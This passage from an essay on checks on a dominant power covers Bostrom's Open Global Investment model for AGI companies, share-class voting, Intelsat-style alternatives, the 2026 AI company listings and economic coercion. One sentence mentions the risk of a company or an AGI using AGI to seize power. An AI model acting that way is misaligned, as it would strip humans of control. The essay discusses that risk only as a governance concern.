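His better reply is that allies invited American power in. Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary, welcomed the offer of Marshall aid in 1947 mainly as a sign that the Americans would not retreat across the Atlantic as they had after the First World War. Many allies have worried more about abandonment than domination. Johnson's description is therefore hard to accept for Western Europe, though less so for Latin America, where the United States intervened repeatedly during the Cold War. However, an invitation shows only that a country wanted protection. The decisions Risse-Kappen studied are better evidence of whether a country could influence its protector.

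Foreign access can also look like capture. Pat Choate's *Agents of Influence* (1990) accused Japan of manipulating the American political system through its lobbyists. Deudney and Ikenberry answer that access which weakens the American state strengthens the wider American system, because it makes allies more willing to accept their subordinate position. That reply makes sense for a strategist but is unlikely to satisfy an American steelworker who blames foreign lobbyists for the loss of his job. It also overlooks that large companies and friendly governments can afford representatives in Washington, while most foreigners cannot. And voters are more likely to demand an end to foreign lobbying as it becomes more effective.

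The most serious weakness is that access depends on domestic politics, and Americans can withdraw it. Ikenberry argued in 2005 that Washington would keep returning to shared rules because economic interdependence requires coordination, unilateral action is expensive, and Americans believe in the rule of law. These are good reasons for restraint, but they can't force a government to show it. He accepted in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* that the order was in crisis, but in *Why American Power Endures* (2022) he still denied that it was in decline.

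American treatment of allies has since tested the argument. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner, including Japan and the European Union, under emergency powers and without a vote in Congress. Ikenberry wrote in 2001 that the separation of powers reduces any one leader's ability to make abrupt or aggressive moves towards other states. The Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs in February 2026, but by then the allies had made concessions to lower them. Beckley's picture of a "rogue superpower" that no longer needs its allies fits this episode better than Ikenberry's account.

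Japan and the European Union negotiated separately for lower rates and did not form a common front against Washington. They may still have valued the old bargain enough to wait for its return. But both relied on American military protection, and the United States could use its central place in finance and technology against them. They therefore had strong reasons to settle even if they no longer trusted the United States.

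## The case for worldwide ownership of the leading AI companies

Lobbying in Washington works best for allies and large companies, but anyone with enough money can buy shares on a stock exchange. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that private companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the work people do. People and governments everywhere, including America's rivals, would be able to buy shares in these companies. Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the long-term risks of AI, offers the model as one option to weigh against others and says he has no great conviction that it is best.

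### The model

Open Global Investment, or OGI, has five elements. AGI companies sell shares widely across borders. Governments use pledges, laws and treaties to make it harder for themselves to expropriate the owners, and the companies help by placing some data centres abroad. The companies adopt stronger internal oversight than large firms usually have. The host government sets safety rules and might also enter a formal partnership with the companies. Countries add whatever international agreements they can reach.

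Bostrom calls the present situation a rough approximation of the model, so his paper is as much an argument against nationalising AI as a plan for something new.

In the one-company version, OGI-1, the host government helps a single firm gain a big lead, for example by subsidising it, letting it buy competitors and restricting their access to chips. In the many-company version, OGI-N, several firms compete. Bostrom doesn't choose between them. A single firm with a long lead could pause to test a dangerous system without losing the race, while competition leaves less power with any one board. Foreign shareholders would have more reason to want votes in OGI-1, because in OGI-N, if they persuaded a company to give up a harmful product, a competitor might sell it instead.

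Bostrom suggests that investors from any one country might own up to 20 per cent of the company. Four countries at that limit would together own 80 per cent, so the cap limits each rival's stake but not total foreign ownership.

A foreign government would have six ways to influence an AGI company:

- vote its shares
- regulate the company's products within its own borders
- sue in American courts, if the company is a public benefit corporation (a business whose charter commits it to a social purpose) and neglects that purpose
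- put diplomatic or economic pressure on Washington
- invoke any international agreements
- as a last resort, seize data centres on its own territory

Only voting and suing depend on ownership. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, allows such suits only from shareholders with a minimum stake. Even without owning any shares, India could bar an AI company from doing business there. Seizing a data centre would give a government chips and buildings, but might not give it a working copy of the best model.

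Bostrom also describes a technical version of the last resort, in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and American data centres run only while enough of them keep sending approval. With nine keyholders and a minimum of four approvals, any six countries could shut down the data centres by withholding approval, but no single country could. Unlike most shareholdings, this would be a real check, provided the United States could not remove the lock.

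### Why a rival might want shares

A government can buy shares in the leading company and still pay for its own AGI project. The shares work like insurance, because if the project comes second, the country's investors still collect part of the winner's profits. A government that would lose less by coming second has less reason to cut corners on safety or sabotage the leader.

Bostrom claims only that foreign stakes might "at the margins" reduce the urgency or scale of rival projects. He expects a country such as China to continue its own project even if it owned many shares in American companies and trusted Washington to respect them, since it would still fear depending on American technology. The shares provide only financial insurance, and money can't make up for falling behind militarily. He can imagine rivals stepping back altogether only in unusual circumstances, such as overwhelming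 evidence that racing would risk human extinction.

Who owns the shares may matter more than how many a country has. Multinationals that build mines or pipelines in countries with unreliable courts often bring in prominent local families as co-investors, who then have a reason to oppose expropriation. Bostrom hopes that American and foreign elites would protect AGI companies in the same way. American investors wouldn't need to care about foreigners to do this, as long as they feared that seizing foreign shares would put their own at risk.

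If AGI made the world extremely rich, even a tiny indirect holding might be enough for anyone. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously, noting that an owner of ten solar systems could satisfy most personal wants about as well as an owner of a thousand galaxies. But he replies that people also care about their position relative to others, and that a visible holding may calm them before the wealth arrives. Governments care about relative position more than most people do, so shares would reassure a rival country's investors more than its generals.

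### Profit without votes

Bostrom's paper allows for different classes of shares, which pay the same profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. In his illustration, anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Class B might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and Class C for founders and other key parties who are citizens of those countries.

Suppose a company issues 1,000 shares, of which 900 are Class A, 90 are Class B and 10 are Class C. They carry 11,800 votes in total.

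| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of profit | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

The Class C holders receive 1 per cent of the profit and win every ordinary vote, even if everyone else votes against them. A country that bought Class A shares up to the 20 per cent cap would collect a fifth of the profit but cast 1.7 per cent of the votes.

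A financial stake is therefore not necessarily a check on the company, and it could even make the Class A holders less willing to restrain it. In a discussion of Bostrom's paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter warned that investors in an AI company lose money if they lobby for rules that lower its value. The same would be true of a government whose national pension fund had invested billions.

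Bostrom says that profits and votes should ideally both be spread widely, so his model permits the example but he does not recommend it. He also explains why AI companies have preferred to stay private. A stock market listing forces them to disclose information that competitors could use, exposes them to activist investors and may weaken the founders' control. One of his remedies is to create several classes of shares, which makes founders willing to sell to investors worldwide but can leave those investors without influence.

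### Would it be fairer than a national project?

Bostrom compares OGI with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. No standard database includes a figure for worldwide share ownership, so he estimates it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, based on the figure for all wealth, 0.89. For the nationalised project he gets 0.96, on the generous assumption that all Americans benefit equally. If a fraction of people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 minus that fraction, and Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population.

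The lower figure for OGI assumes that ownership of AGI companies would be distributed like share ownership in general. But founders, employees and early backers own large parts of these companies, and later buyers pay prices that already reflect much of the expected success.

Bostrom applies the comparison to both money and influence, but it is harder to defend for influence. If the world had only 1,000 people and each owned one of the 1,000 shares in the table, profits would be perfectly equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0, but the coefficient for votes would be about 0.90. Many investors also own shares only through funds, and the fund manager usually votes for them. Bostrom notes that three American managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large companies of the S&P 500 index. He compares this to citizens delegating power to elected politicians,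 but savers in Brazil, for example, can't vote BlackRock's managers out.

The comparison also treats American political control inconsistently. It counts this control as all the influence over the nationalised project, but its Gini figure for OGI covers only shareholders, even though the American government could still regulate the company, tax it and stop its products.

Bostrom points out that some of the omitted factors favour OGI. Other countries could tax their residents' dividends and spend the money on people who own no shares, and competition among several companies would pass some of the gains to customers. Still, a gap of about 0.05 between two rough estimates is weak evidence. Bostrom's better argument is that nationalisation would give 95.8 per cent of humanity no legal claim.

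### Objections and replies

The model relies on secure property rights, and a leading AGI company might emerge in a country that lacks them. A LessWrong commenter raised this problem about China, where courts are less independent and the Communist Party intervenes in companies. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version of the model would by definition reliably protect foreign investors, so the objection makes such a version less likely but no less desirable. The reply is logically sound, but the model is still of little use in the country where Americans would most want a check.

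The August 2025 version of Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that US law protects foreign investors' property better than it protects other countries' rights under a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, leaving the other countries without a remedy in American courts. The Fifth Amendment, by contrast, requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce it. Bostrom accepts that emergencies have led to exceptions, including freezes and seizures of foreign assets.

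If the US government bought out every foreign shareholder at the market price, they would get their money but lose their votes and their influence over the companies. The government can also direct a company without taking any of its shares, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

Other commenters asked what would stop a company from using AGI to seize power, or stop an AGI from doing so itself. Bostrom agreed that OGI does not specifically address an AGI that acts on its own, and said that other governance models share the problem. He sees some advantage in having two veto points, since both the company and the host government would have to approve a dangerous step, whereas officials alone would decide in a government project. This is a fair point about abuses inside the host country. The two vetoes would protect foreigners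 less, because foreigners would hold neither, and the vetoes might stop being independent if the company and the government became close partners.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected that OGI would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors who had increased the risk of human extinction. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion because he did not want to add to that risk. A fund manager would also have held the votes attached to his shares.

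Bostrom answered that the economy seldom ties rewards to such risks, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating money people invested under the existing rules. He suggested that moral praise and blame might be a better response. He would also allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes or gains above a trillion dollars, though rates close to 100 per cent would amount to confiscation. His answer deals better with people who have already invested than with those still deciding, because a firm promise to let winners keep most of their gains makes a dangerous gamble more attractive. Another commenter proposed strict liability for near-disasters, which would reduce that incentive and could fit within OGI.

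### An organisation of governments instead

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, proposes governments as owners. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members invested and received votes according to their use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes but needed another 12.5 per cent for important decisions, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. The requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of those decisions after 60 days of deadlock. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

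Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this precedent into a detailed plan. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries that stopped training the most advanced models would receive some of the rest free, and other investors could buy what remained, though only countries would vote. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight.

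The rule gives outsiders a much stronger check than the Class A shares in the table, even though the other founders would own less than a single country could under Bostrom's cap. Even five votes in a thousand can matter if the rules require them, and without such a rule a bloc of 499 can be outvoted. The plan is also not clearly less equal than OGI. The nine founding countries have about 9 per cent of the world's people, and if their citizens shared a project equally, its Gini coefficient would be about 0.91, within Bostrom's range for OGI. The actual plan would favour Americans within that group but also reserve some equity for other countries.

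Bostrom thinks OGI would be faster to set up than an official organisation, would need less public money and would give influential private investors a reason to defend the project. He concedes that governments might find an official organisation more legitimate and could get better tax terms from it, since by default the host country collects most of the tax on a company's profits. Intelsat was also easier to arrange than an AGI project would be, Forethought explains, because the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed foreign consent for ground stations. In an AGI project, the United States would have to want something comparable from its partners, and Forethought suggests chips, chipmaking equipment and talent.

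### Ownership and control in late 2026

When Bostrom published his paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were all private companies. Two of the three have since turned to the stock market, which moves them closer to his first element, wide international shareholding, but they have given the new shareholders little control.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange in June. It raised $75 billion, more than any previous listing, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's potential mega IPO joins ranks of world's biggest listings* (2026). Small investors in Britain and Switzerland could take part, and SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) offered retail investors in the European Union up to 55,555,555 shares, less than half a per cent of the company.

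Those shares carry one vote each, compared with ten for Musk's Class B shares. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the offering, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator. CII (2026), an American association of pension funds and other large investors, protested that Class B holders would also elect 51 per cent of the directors on their own. Some pension officials had complained earlier that only a vote of Class B shares could remove Musk from his job, and Fortune (2026) reported that this would require his own vote.

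Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was due to start trading on 19 November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a structure that separates profit from control even more completely than Bostrom's example. A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits. The public buys Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9 per cent, so foreigners could buy all of them and still lose a general vote. Another single share lets an independent trust, set up to protect Anthropic's public mission, choose a majority of the board.

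The founders also own Class A shares, about 3.2 per cent each after the offering, as Financial Express calculates from the prospectus. Together with their special share, these give them about 61 per cent of the general vote. Technology companies, including Nvidia and Google, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares with no ordinary votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO* (2026).

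Foreign governments already own shares in the leading AI companies. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic and owns about 1 per cent of it, according to an unnamed source cited in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). If those are Class A shares, they carry about half a per cent of the general vote. MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, has bought into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A stake the size of GIC's carries very little voting power, though a company may listen to such an investor for other reasons, such as the prospect of more money or sites for data centres.

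OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is not publicly traded. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control when the company restructured in October 2025, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, said it owned about 11 per cent at the end of 2025. The Foundation appoints the directors, so even a stake as large as SoftBank's carries no power to choose the board.

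Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation could each replace company directors who neglected safety. Founders often defend such control as protection from shareholders who want quick profits. But the trustees and the Foundation's directors don't answer to foreign investors or their governments.

American investment screening further limits the influence that foreigners can gain by buying shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can block foreigners from gaining control of a company and sometimes from buying a large minority stake. It can also approve a purchase on condition that the buyer gives up votes or access to information. Since a 2018 law, it can review smaller investments in sensitive technology if they give the investor a board seat, secret technical information or a part in important decisions. In a February 2025 memorandum,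 the White House promised to keep welcoming passive foreign investment while restricting investors linked to China. The US government is therefore most willing to accept foreign shareholders who have no say in the company. China could hardly buy 20 per cent of Anthropic under these rules, even if it wanted to spend the $280 billion that the stake would cost at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

China reviews foreign investment on security grounds too, and keeps a list of industries in which it restricts foreign investment. Its large internet companies have often avoided these restrictions by selling foreigners shares in an offshore company that has contracts with the Chinese business. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen AI models, has used this arrangement. The shareholders depend on Chinese courts to enforce the contracts. The state has also taken small stakes with special rights, sometimes called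 golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and received a seat on the subsidiary's board.

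## The case that openness helps the stronger side

Washington and Beijing screen foreign investment because each fears what a rival could do with it. Realists argue more broadly that a dominant power that invests in a rising one is building its own rival. Scholars of economic coercion argue that an economic tie gives power to whichever side could more easily do without it. A dominant power can also open itself to foreign capital and immigrants, and perhaps attract more of both than its challengers can.

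### Building a rival

Trade and investment usually benefit both countries, so most economists would recommend them. Many realists also care about relative gains, or which country benefits more, because no world government protects states from one another and a state can turn extra wealth into weapons. By this reasoning, a government may sensibly refuse a profitable deal that would help a rival even more.

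In *The Inevitable Rivalry*, Mearsheimer (2021) applies this reasoning to American policy after the Cold War. China's output per person was then one seventy-fifth of America's, but China had nearly five times as many people. If it grew rich, he argues, it would build a formidable military and try to dominate Asia. The United States had done the same in the Western Hemisphere, so he doesn't consider China unusually aggressive, and he expects that a democratic China would behave the same way.

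American leaders instead encouraged investment in China and welcomed it into the world trading system, hoping that it would become freer and more cooperative. Mearsheimer says this may have been "the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history". When the Soviet threat disappeared, he would have ended China's normal tariff treatment and demanded harsher trade terms. He would also have kept China out of the World Trade Organization, restricted exports of advanced technology to it and kept the barriers to American direct investment there. He argues that Washington could have used sanctions and security guarantees to get other countries to do the same.

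These policies would have hurt Americans too, but Mearsheimer thinks the loss would have been worth it. At the time, America's economy was worth roughly $6 trillion, and China's was about a fifteenth of that size. A trade restriction that cost each country $12 billion would have reduced American output by 0.2 per cent and Chinese output by 3 per cent. He thinks China would still have risen, but much later, and would have remained too weak to seek control of its region.

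Someone who wants counterweights to American power could accept most of this account. If foreign money and markets made China strong, then open integration produced a counterweight, which is what Mearsheimer objects to. But his advice also shows why the strategy would be hard to repeat. Even if a rising power welcomes foreign investors, the dominant power can forbid its own companies to invest there.

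Ikenberry, Nathan and colleagues (2022) answered him separately in *A Rival of America's Making?*, an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*. Ikenberry concedes that integration did not make China liberal or cooperative. He replies that containment would have needed allies who saw China as a threat, and American politicians and businesses willing to give up profits for decades, neither of which existed. Even a 1992 Pentagon document aimed at preventing any new superpower from emerging named Germany and Japan as the potential rivals. Ikenberry thinks China would have risen anyway, with more grievances, while other countries took the business Americans refused.

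He does regret that the West let China accept favourable trade terms while ignoring commitments on human rights and the rule of law, so that the international order came to resemble a shopping mall more than a club. Stricter conditions would have required democracies to be united, and he thinks Mearsheimer's approach would have divided them.

In RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022), Michael Mazarr counters Mearsheimer with Mearsheimer's own 2014 claim that the United States could not slow China's growth "in any meaningful way", because other countries would replace any American trade and investment. Mearsheimer could fairly answer that China depended on America much more in the 1990s, though that answer is stronger for trade than for investment. The United States bought about a fifth of China's exports by 2000, but American companies supplied less than a tenth of the direct investment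 that China received in the 1990s, about half of which came through Hong Kong.

Mearsheimer agrees that containment lacked support at the time, but blames this on a foreign policy establishment that was "enamored with engagement". He believes that determined leaders could have won people over to containment. That is hard to test, and the companies that lobbied for China in the 1990s would have fought those leaders.

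The harm done by the supposed blunder also depends on how strong China becomes. Mearsheimer calculates that if China reaches half of America's output per person by 2050, its economy will be 1.8 times the size of America's. Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that China will get that far, because its population is ageing. He also notes that China's neighbours distrust it and often turn to the United States for protection. Beckley reports that China's relative GDP has fallen since 2020, which supports Nathan's doubts. But China does not have to overtake the United States to be a dangerous opponent, and Mearsheimer told CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade, that China was already a close second in military power.

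### Who needs the tie more

When Ikenberry wishes the West had set conditions, he assumes it could have threatened to withhold access to its markets. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, explained when such threats work. Economists mostly ignored the book, as Barry Eichengreen recounted in March 2026, but it has since inspired the field of geoeconomics.

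Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade gives a state power. The "supply effect" is that imports such as oil and metals make a country richer and better able to fight. The "influence effect" comes from the power to stop trading. A country loses its gains from trade if the trade ends, so the country that gains more is easier to threaten. If a break would cost one country 1 per cent of its income and the other 10 per cent, the first can credibly threaten a break, and the second will make large concessions to avoid it.

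The loss from a cutoff in trade depends on how easily a country could find other customers and suppliers, and on how badly its people would suffer in the meantime. Bulgaria sent more than half of its exports to Germany in 1938, but supplied less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Germany could easily have replaced Bulgarian tobacco, but Bulgarian farmers had few other buyers. Germany also often paid more than the world price, which gave exporters in the region a reason to want good relations with Berlin. China gave American companies a similar reason to want good relations with Beijing in the 1990s, although China was then the weaker country.

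A stake in a powerful country gives foreigners a reason to want influence over it, but it also gives the country something to take from them, which weakens the hope that they can restrain it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The reserves had given Moscow no say over Western policy, and the prospect of losing them had not stopped the invasion, so dependence does not necessarily make a country easier to control, even though it makes punishment easier.

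Immigration can create the same kind of dependence. Tajikistan relies heavily on money its citizens earn in Russia. When a Tajik court sentenced a Russian pilot and his Estonian colleague to long prison terms in November 2011, Russia rounded up hundreds of Tajik workers for deportation. Tajikistan freed both men two weeks later. A rising power that admits many foreign workers could gain similar leverage over its poorer neighbours, but very little over the dominant power, which sends it few workers.

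### Watching the network and cutting others off

Hirschman mainly studied trade between pairs of countries. In *Weaponised Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) study the networks through which banks send payment instructions and computers exchange data. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two leading liberal theorists, had expected such networks to become less lopsided as new connections formed. Farrell and Newman argue that the opposite happened. A bank gains most by joining the network that other banks already use, so most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. Businesses built these hubs to save money, and governments later found that they could use them against other countries.

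SWIFT, a cooperative that carries messages between banks, is the clearest case. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it had about 11,000 members in more than 200 countries, and a bank could hardly do international business without it.

A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could observe every inmate. Payment records, for example, may reveal which companies supply a rival's weapons programme. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". A country without access then has to trade through slower and more expensive channels, if it can find any.

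To use a hub on its territory against other states, a government also needs laws that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. Farrell and Newman argue that Washington could watch internet traffic without its allies' help but lacked the legal means to cut other states off. In finance it could both watch other states and cut them off, but only if its allies agreed, because SWIFT is based near Brussels.

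A dispute over Iran in 2018 tested that condition. President Trump left the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions, which also applied to foreign firms with no presence in the United States. European governments objected, and the French finance minister complained that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet". SWIFT nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks that November, and European banks needed dollars too much to risk losing access to them. Allied consent may therefore matter less than Farrell and Newman suggest.

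Britain held a similar position before the First World War as the centre of world trade, finance and insurance. It planned to use its near monopoly over commercial communications to disrupt its enemies' economies. Foreigners used these services because they were cheap and reliable, much as they use American ones today.

A rising power that joins the dominant power's networks can reach customers and lenders worldwide. But it also lets its rival see much of what it buys and sells, and it may be unable to leave when relations deteriorate. Restraint from within requires that foreigners be able to hold assets and do business inside the dominant power, and this openness gives that power more ways to coerce them.

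### Why coercion can wear out

In *Network and Structural Power*, Drezner (2026) finds that the United States is weakening its own position by coercing others too often. It once followed what he calls an inclusive strategy, in which it tried to bring as many countries as possible into its networks and reassured them that it would rarely use those networks against them. It now follows what he calls an extractive strategy, using their dependence to obtain concessions from allies as well as enemies.

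Countries join a network because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risk of coercion. An occasional punishment can strengthen the state that controls the network, because others see what it could do and avoid provoking it. But when punishment becomes routine, membership looks riskier and an inferior alternative becomes worth adopting.

Russia's gas pipelines gave it less lasting power over Europe than officials in Russia, Europe and America had believed before 2022. Europe found other suppliers faster than almost anyone had expected, although it paid heavily for them, and Russia could not sell all the gas Europe stopped buying to other customers. The comparison with American networks is imperfect, because a country can switch gas suppliers without persuading its neighbours to do the same, whereas a new payment system is of little use until many banks join.

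Excessive demands can also make coercion fail. The talks with Iran that began in 2012 dealt only with its nuclear programme and produced an agreement in 2015. After abandoning that agreement, the first Trump administration made twelve demands, eight of them unrelated to nuclear weapons. The memorandum the United States and Iran reached in June 2026 fell well short of those demands and of the original deal.

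Drezner reports that the United States attempts coercion more often than before but succeeds at about the same rate. He supports this with an article he published in 2019, which provides little evidence about the years since. If Washington tried more often at the same success rate, it would also succeed more times in total, though its threats might still look less impressive than their number suggests.

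China is building alternatives, but its payment system, CIPS, has only 194 direct participants, whereas SWIFT has more than 11,500 members. This comparison understates CIPS's reach because many other banks use it through the direct participants. But CIPS also works with SWIFT and cannot yet fully replace it. Drezner himself calls the world's move away from the dollar "marginal and slow-motion" and accepts that the United States still has more network power than any other country. The evidence that American coercion angers allies is therefore much better than the evidence that they are leaving. Drezner warns, however, that a network can look irreplaceable until shortly before its users abandon it.

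The possibility of leaving gives weaker states a check that does not depend on access to anyone in Washington. It works best for those with somewhere else to go, and Drezner thinks China is better able to resist than anyone else. During the trade war of 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars and weapons. China processes most of the world's supply, and Drezner credits this dominance with forcing the Trump administration to reverse course. The United States could less easily do without the trade, and it gave way, as Hirschman would have predicted. China had gained this leverage mainly through industrial policy and by making things that other countries needed, rather than through foreign shareholders or immigrants.

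### Using immigration to keep the leader ahead

A dominant power that fears being overtaken can also try to grow faster. Quartz calls holding back China's growth the worst way to preserve American power and recommends faster growth at home. David Denkenberger suggests in *Possible way of reducing great power war probability* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2019) that the United States could grow faster through immigration.

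Denkenberger begins with Allison's finding that most past challenges to a leading power ended in war, though he warns against applying the proportion literally to the present. He reasons that if a change of leading power is dangerous, it may be worth preventing one. He therefore wants a strong leading power for the sake of peace, in line with power transition theory, whereas people who favour counterweights want its rivals to catch up.

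China's economy was already larger than America's after adjusting for China's lower prices. Denkenberger aims to keep the United States ahead at market exchange rates. He put American growth at about 2 per cent a year and China's at about 6 per cent, down from 8. He also estimated that immigration to the United States had peaked at about 4.5 per cent of the population a year and was recently about 0.5 per cent. If output grew in line with population, a return to the peak would add four percentage points to growth, enough to match China.

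Denkenberger's figure of 4.5 per cent is too high. It is nearly three times the highest rate in the annual immigration statistics that the US government has published since 1820. That rate was 1.6 per cent, in 1854, when 427,833 immigrants joined a population of about 26.6 million. The largest number before the First World War, nearly 1.3 million in 1907, was about 1.5 per cent of the population. These totals do not subtract people who left again, so net immigration was lower still.

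The correction makes a large difference. In the late 2010s, about a million people a year became permanent residents of the United States, or 0.3 per cent of the population. Returning to the true peak immigration rate would mean admitting about 5.5 million people a year, whereas a rate of 4.5 per cent would mean admitting about 15 million. Returning to the true peak would add about 1.3 percentage points to growth, for a total of 3.3 per cent, well short of the 6 per cent that Denkenberger wanted to match.

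Even so, the smaller increase could matter. Suppose China's GDP starts at 64 per cent of America's, Beckley's figure for 2024, and grows by 4.5 per cent a year at constant exchange rates. The United States would stay ahead for about 18 years if its economy grew by 2 per cent a year, and for about 39 years if it grew by 3.3 per cent.

| Immigration per year | US growth | Years until China draws level |
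|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (late 2010s) | 2.0% | 18 |
| 1.6% (true peak) | 3.3% | 39 |
| 4.5% (Denkenberger's peak) | 6.2% | Never |

These figures rely on Denkenberger's assumption that GDP rises in step with population. They also hold China's growth constant for decades, which is unlikely. Denkenberger expected such high immigration to slow the growth of output per person, and he worried that appealing to Americans' pride in staying first might stir up the nationalism that makes conflict more likely. Getting voters' consent would be much harder than finding space, since a single large country as densely populated as South Korea could house billions of people.

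The United States would start with a large advantage over China. It has more than 40 million foreign-born residents, while China's 2020 census counted fewer than a million foreigners on the mainland. The American population is also smaller, so a million newcomers would enlarge it by about 0.3 per cent, compared with about 0.07 per cent for China's. Every migrant who left China for the United States would help the American economy and take a worker from China's, though China is so populous that the loss would barely matter. Denkenberger thought such migration would also improve relations.

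A country's advantage in attracting people is useful only if its government lets them in. Drezner reports that foreign enrolment at American universities fell by 17 per cent in the fall of 2025, while universities in Europe and East Asia gained foreign students. The Institute of International Education found that drop among new foreign students, but total foreign enrolment fell only slightly. Drezner blames American immigration and research policies, and warns that talented people who settle elsewhere could lead others to follow.

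Openness therefore favours whichever country attracts more foreign capital and workers in proportion to its size. If a rising power and the dominant power gain in the same proportion, the rising power catches up no sooner than it would have otherwise. The dominant power often has the advantage because it can offer higher wages, larger financial markets and better-known universities. A rising power is most likely to gain ground when the dominant power turns people away or gives investors reason to fear for their money.

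## Whether foreign capital and immigration speed up growth

Realists such as Mearsheimer regret that foreign capital helped China rise, while people who want a counterweight to American power hope it will help other countries rise too. Both assume that foreign capital and immigrants speed up a country's growth. Economists have tested this on data going back to the 1860s, and the results vary by period and by the kind of capital or migrant.

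The main difficulty is reverse causation. British investors lent heavily to Canada around 1900 because they expected prairie wheat to make money, and Canada then grew quickly. Someone who simply compared countries would attribute all of that growth to the loans, including any that the wheat would have produced without them. Reverse causation can also make foreign capital look harmful. A country that is growing fast for other reasons may save more and need fewer loans, so borrowing less will seem to be the better policy.

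### Foreign capital before 1914

Governments put almost no controls on capital in the decades before the First World War, and British savers bought bonds from railways, cities and governments all over the world. Foreign money paid for up to half of all investment in Australia, Canada, Argentina and Brazil.

Bordo and Meissner (2007), in *Foreign Capital and Economic Growth in the First Era of Globalization*, studied up to 20 countries from 1880 to 1913. They estimated how income per head changed when a country raised more money in London relative to its GDP, controlling for population growth, schooling, exports and fixed differences between countries. In the twelve countries with data on saving, a rise of one standard deviation (about 3.5 per cent of GDP) was associated with income per head about 7 per cent higher in the long run. Growth was about half a percentage point faster for five to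 seven years and then returned to normal. In the full sample, the gain was about half as large. Most of it took years to appear, as one would expect of money spent on railways and harbours.

The inflows were also associated with financial crises. A crisis typically cut income by 1.5 to 3 per cent in the following year. Countries usually recovered the loss after a banking or currency crisis, but in the larger sample, government defaults permanently lowered income by about 3.5 per cent. Canada and Argentina both borrowed heavily, but Canada avoided severe crises while Argentina had several. In Bordo and Meissner's simple comparison, income per head grew by 1.4 per cent a year in countries that borrowed heavily and 1.3 per cent in those that borrowed lightly, so the gain from foreign capital appears only after statistical adjustment.

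Bordo and Meissner tried to rule out reverse causation by using changes in British investment and interest rates, which altered the supply of loans for reasons unrelated to the borrowers. The estimated gain from foreign capital shrank and was no longer statistically significant. A test for reverse causation found none, but the British variables predicted the inflows poorly, so the test would probably have missed it.

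Schularick and Steger, in *Financial Integration, Investment, and Economic Growth*, studied the same era with 24 countries that produced more than 80 per cent of world output. They used five-year averages to smooth out booms and slumps. An extra capital inflow worth 1 per cent of GDP was associated with growth about 0.1 percentage points faster. To address reverse causation, they used each country's earlier record to predict its later inflows. This should remove the effect of a burst of growth on lending in the same years, but it can't remove the effect of growth that investors expected.

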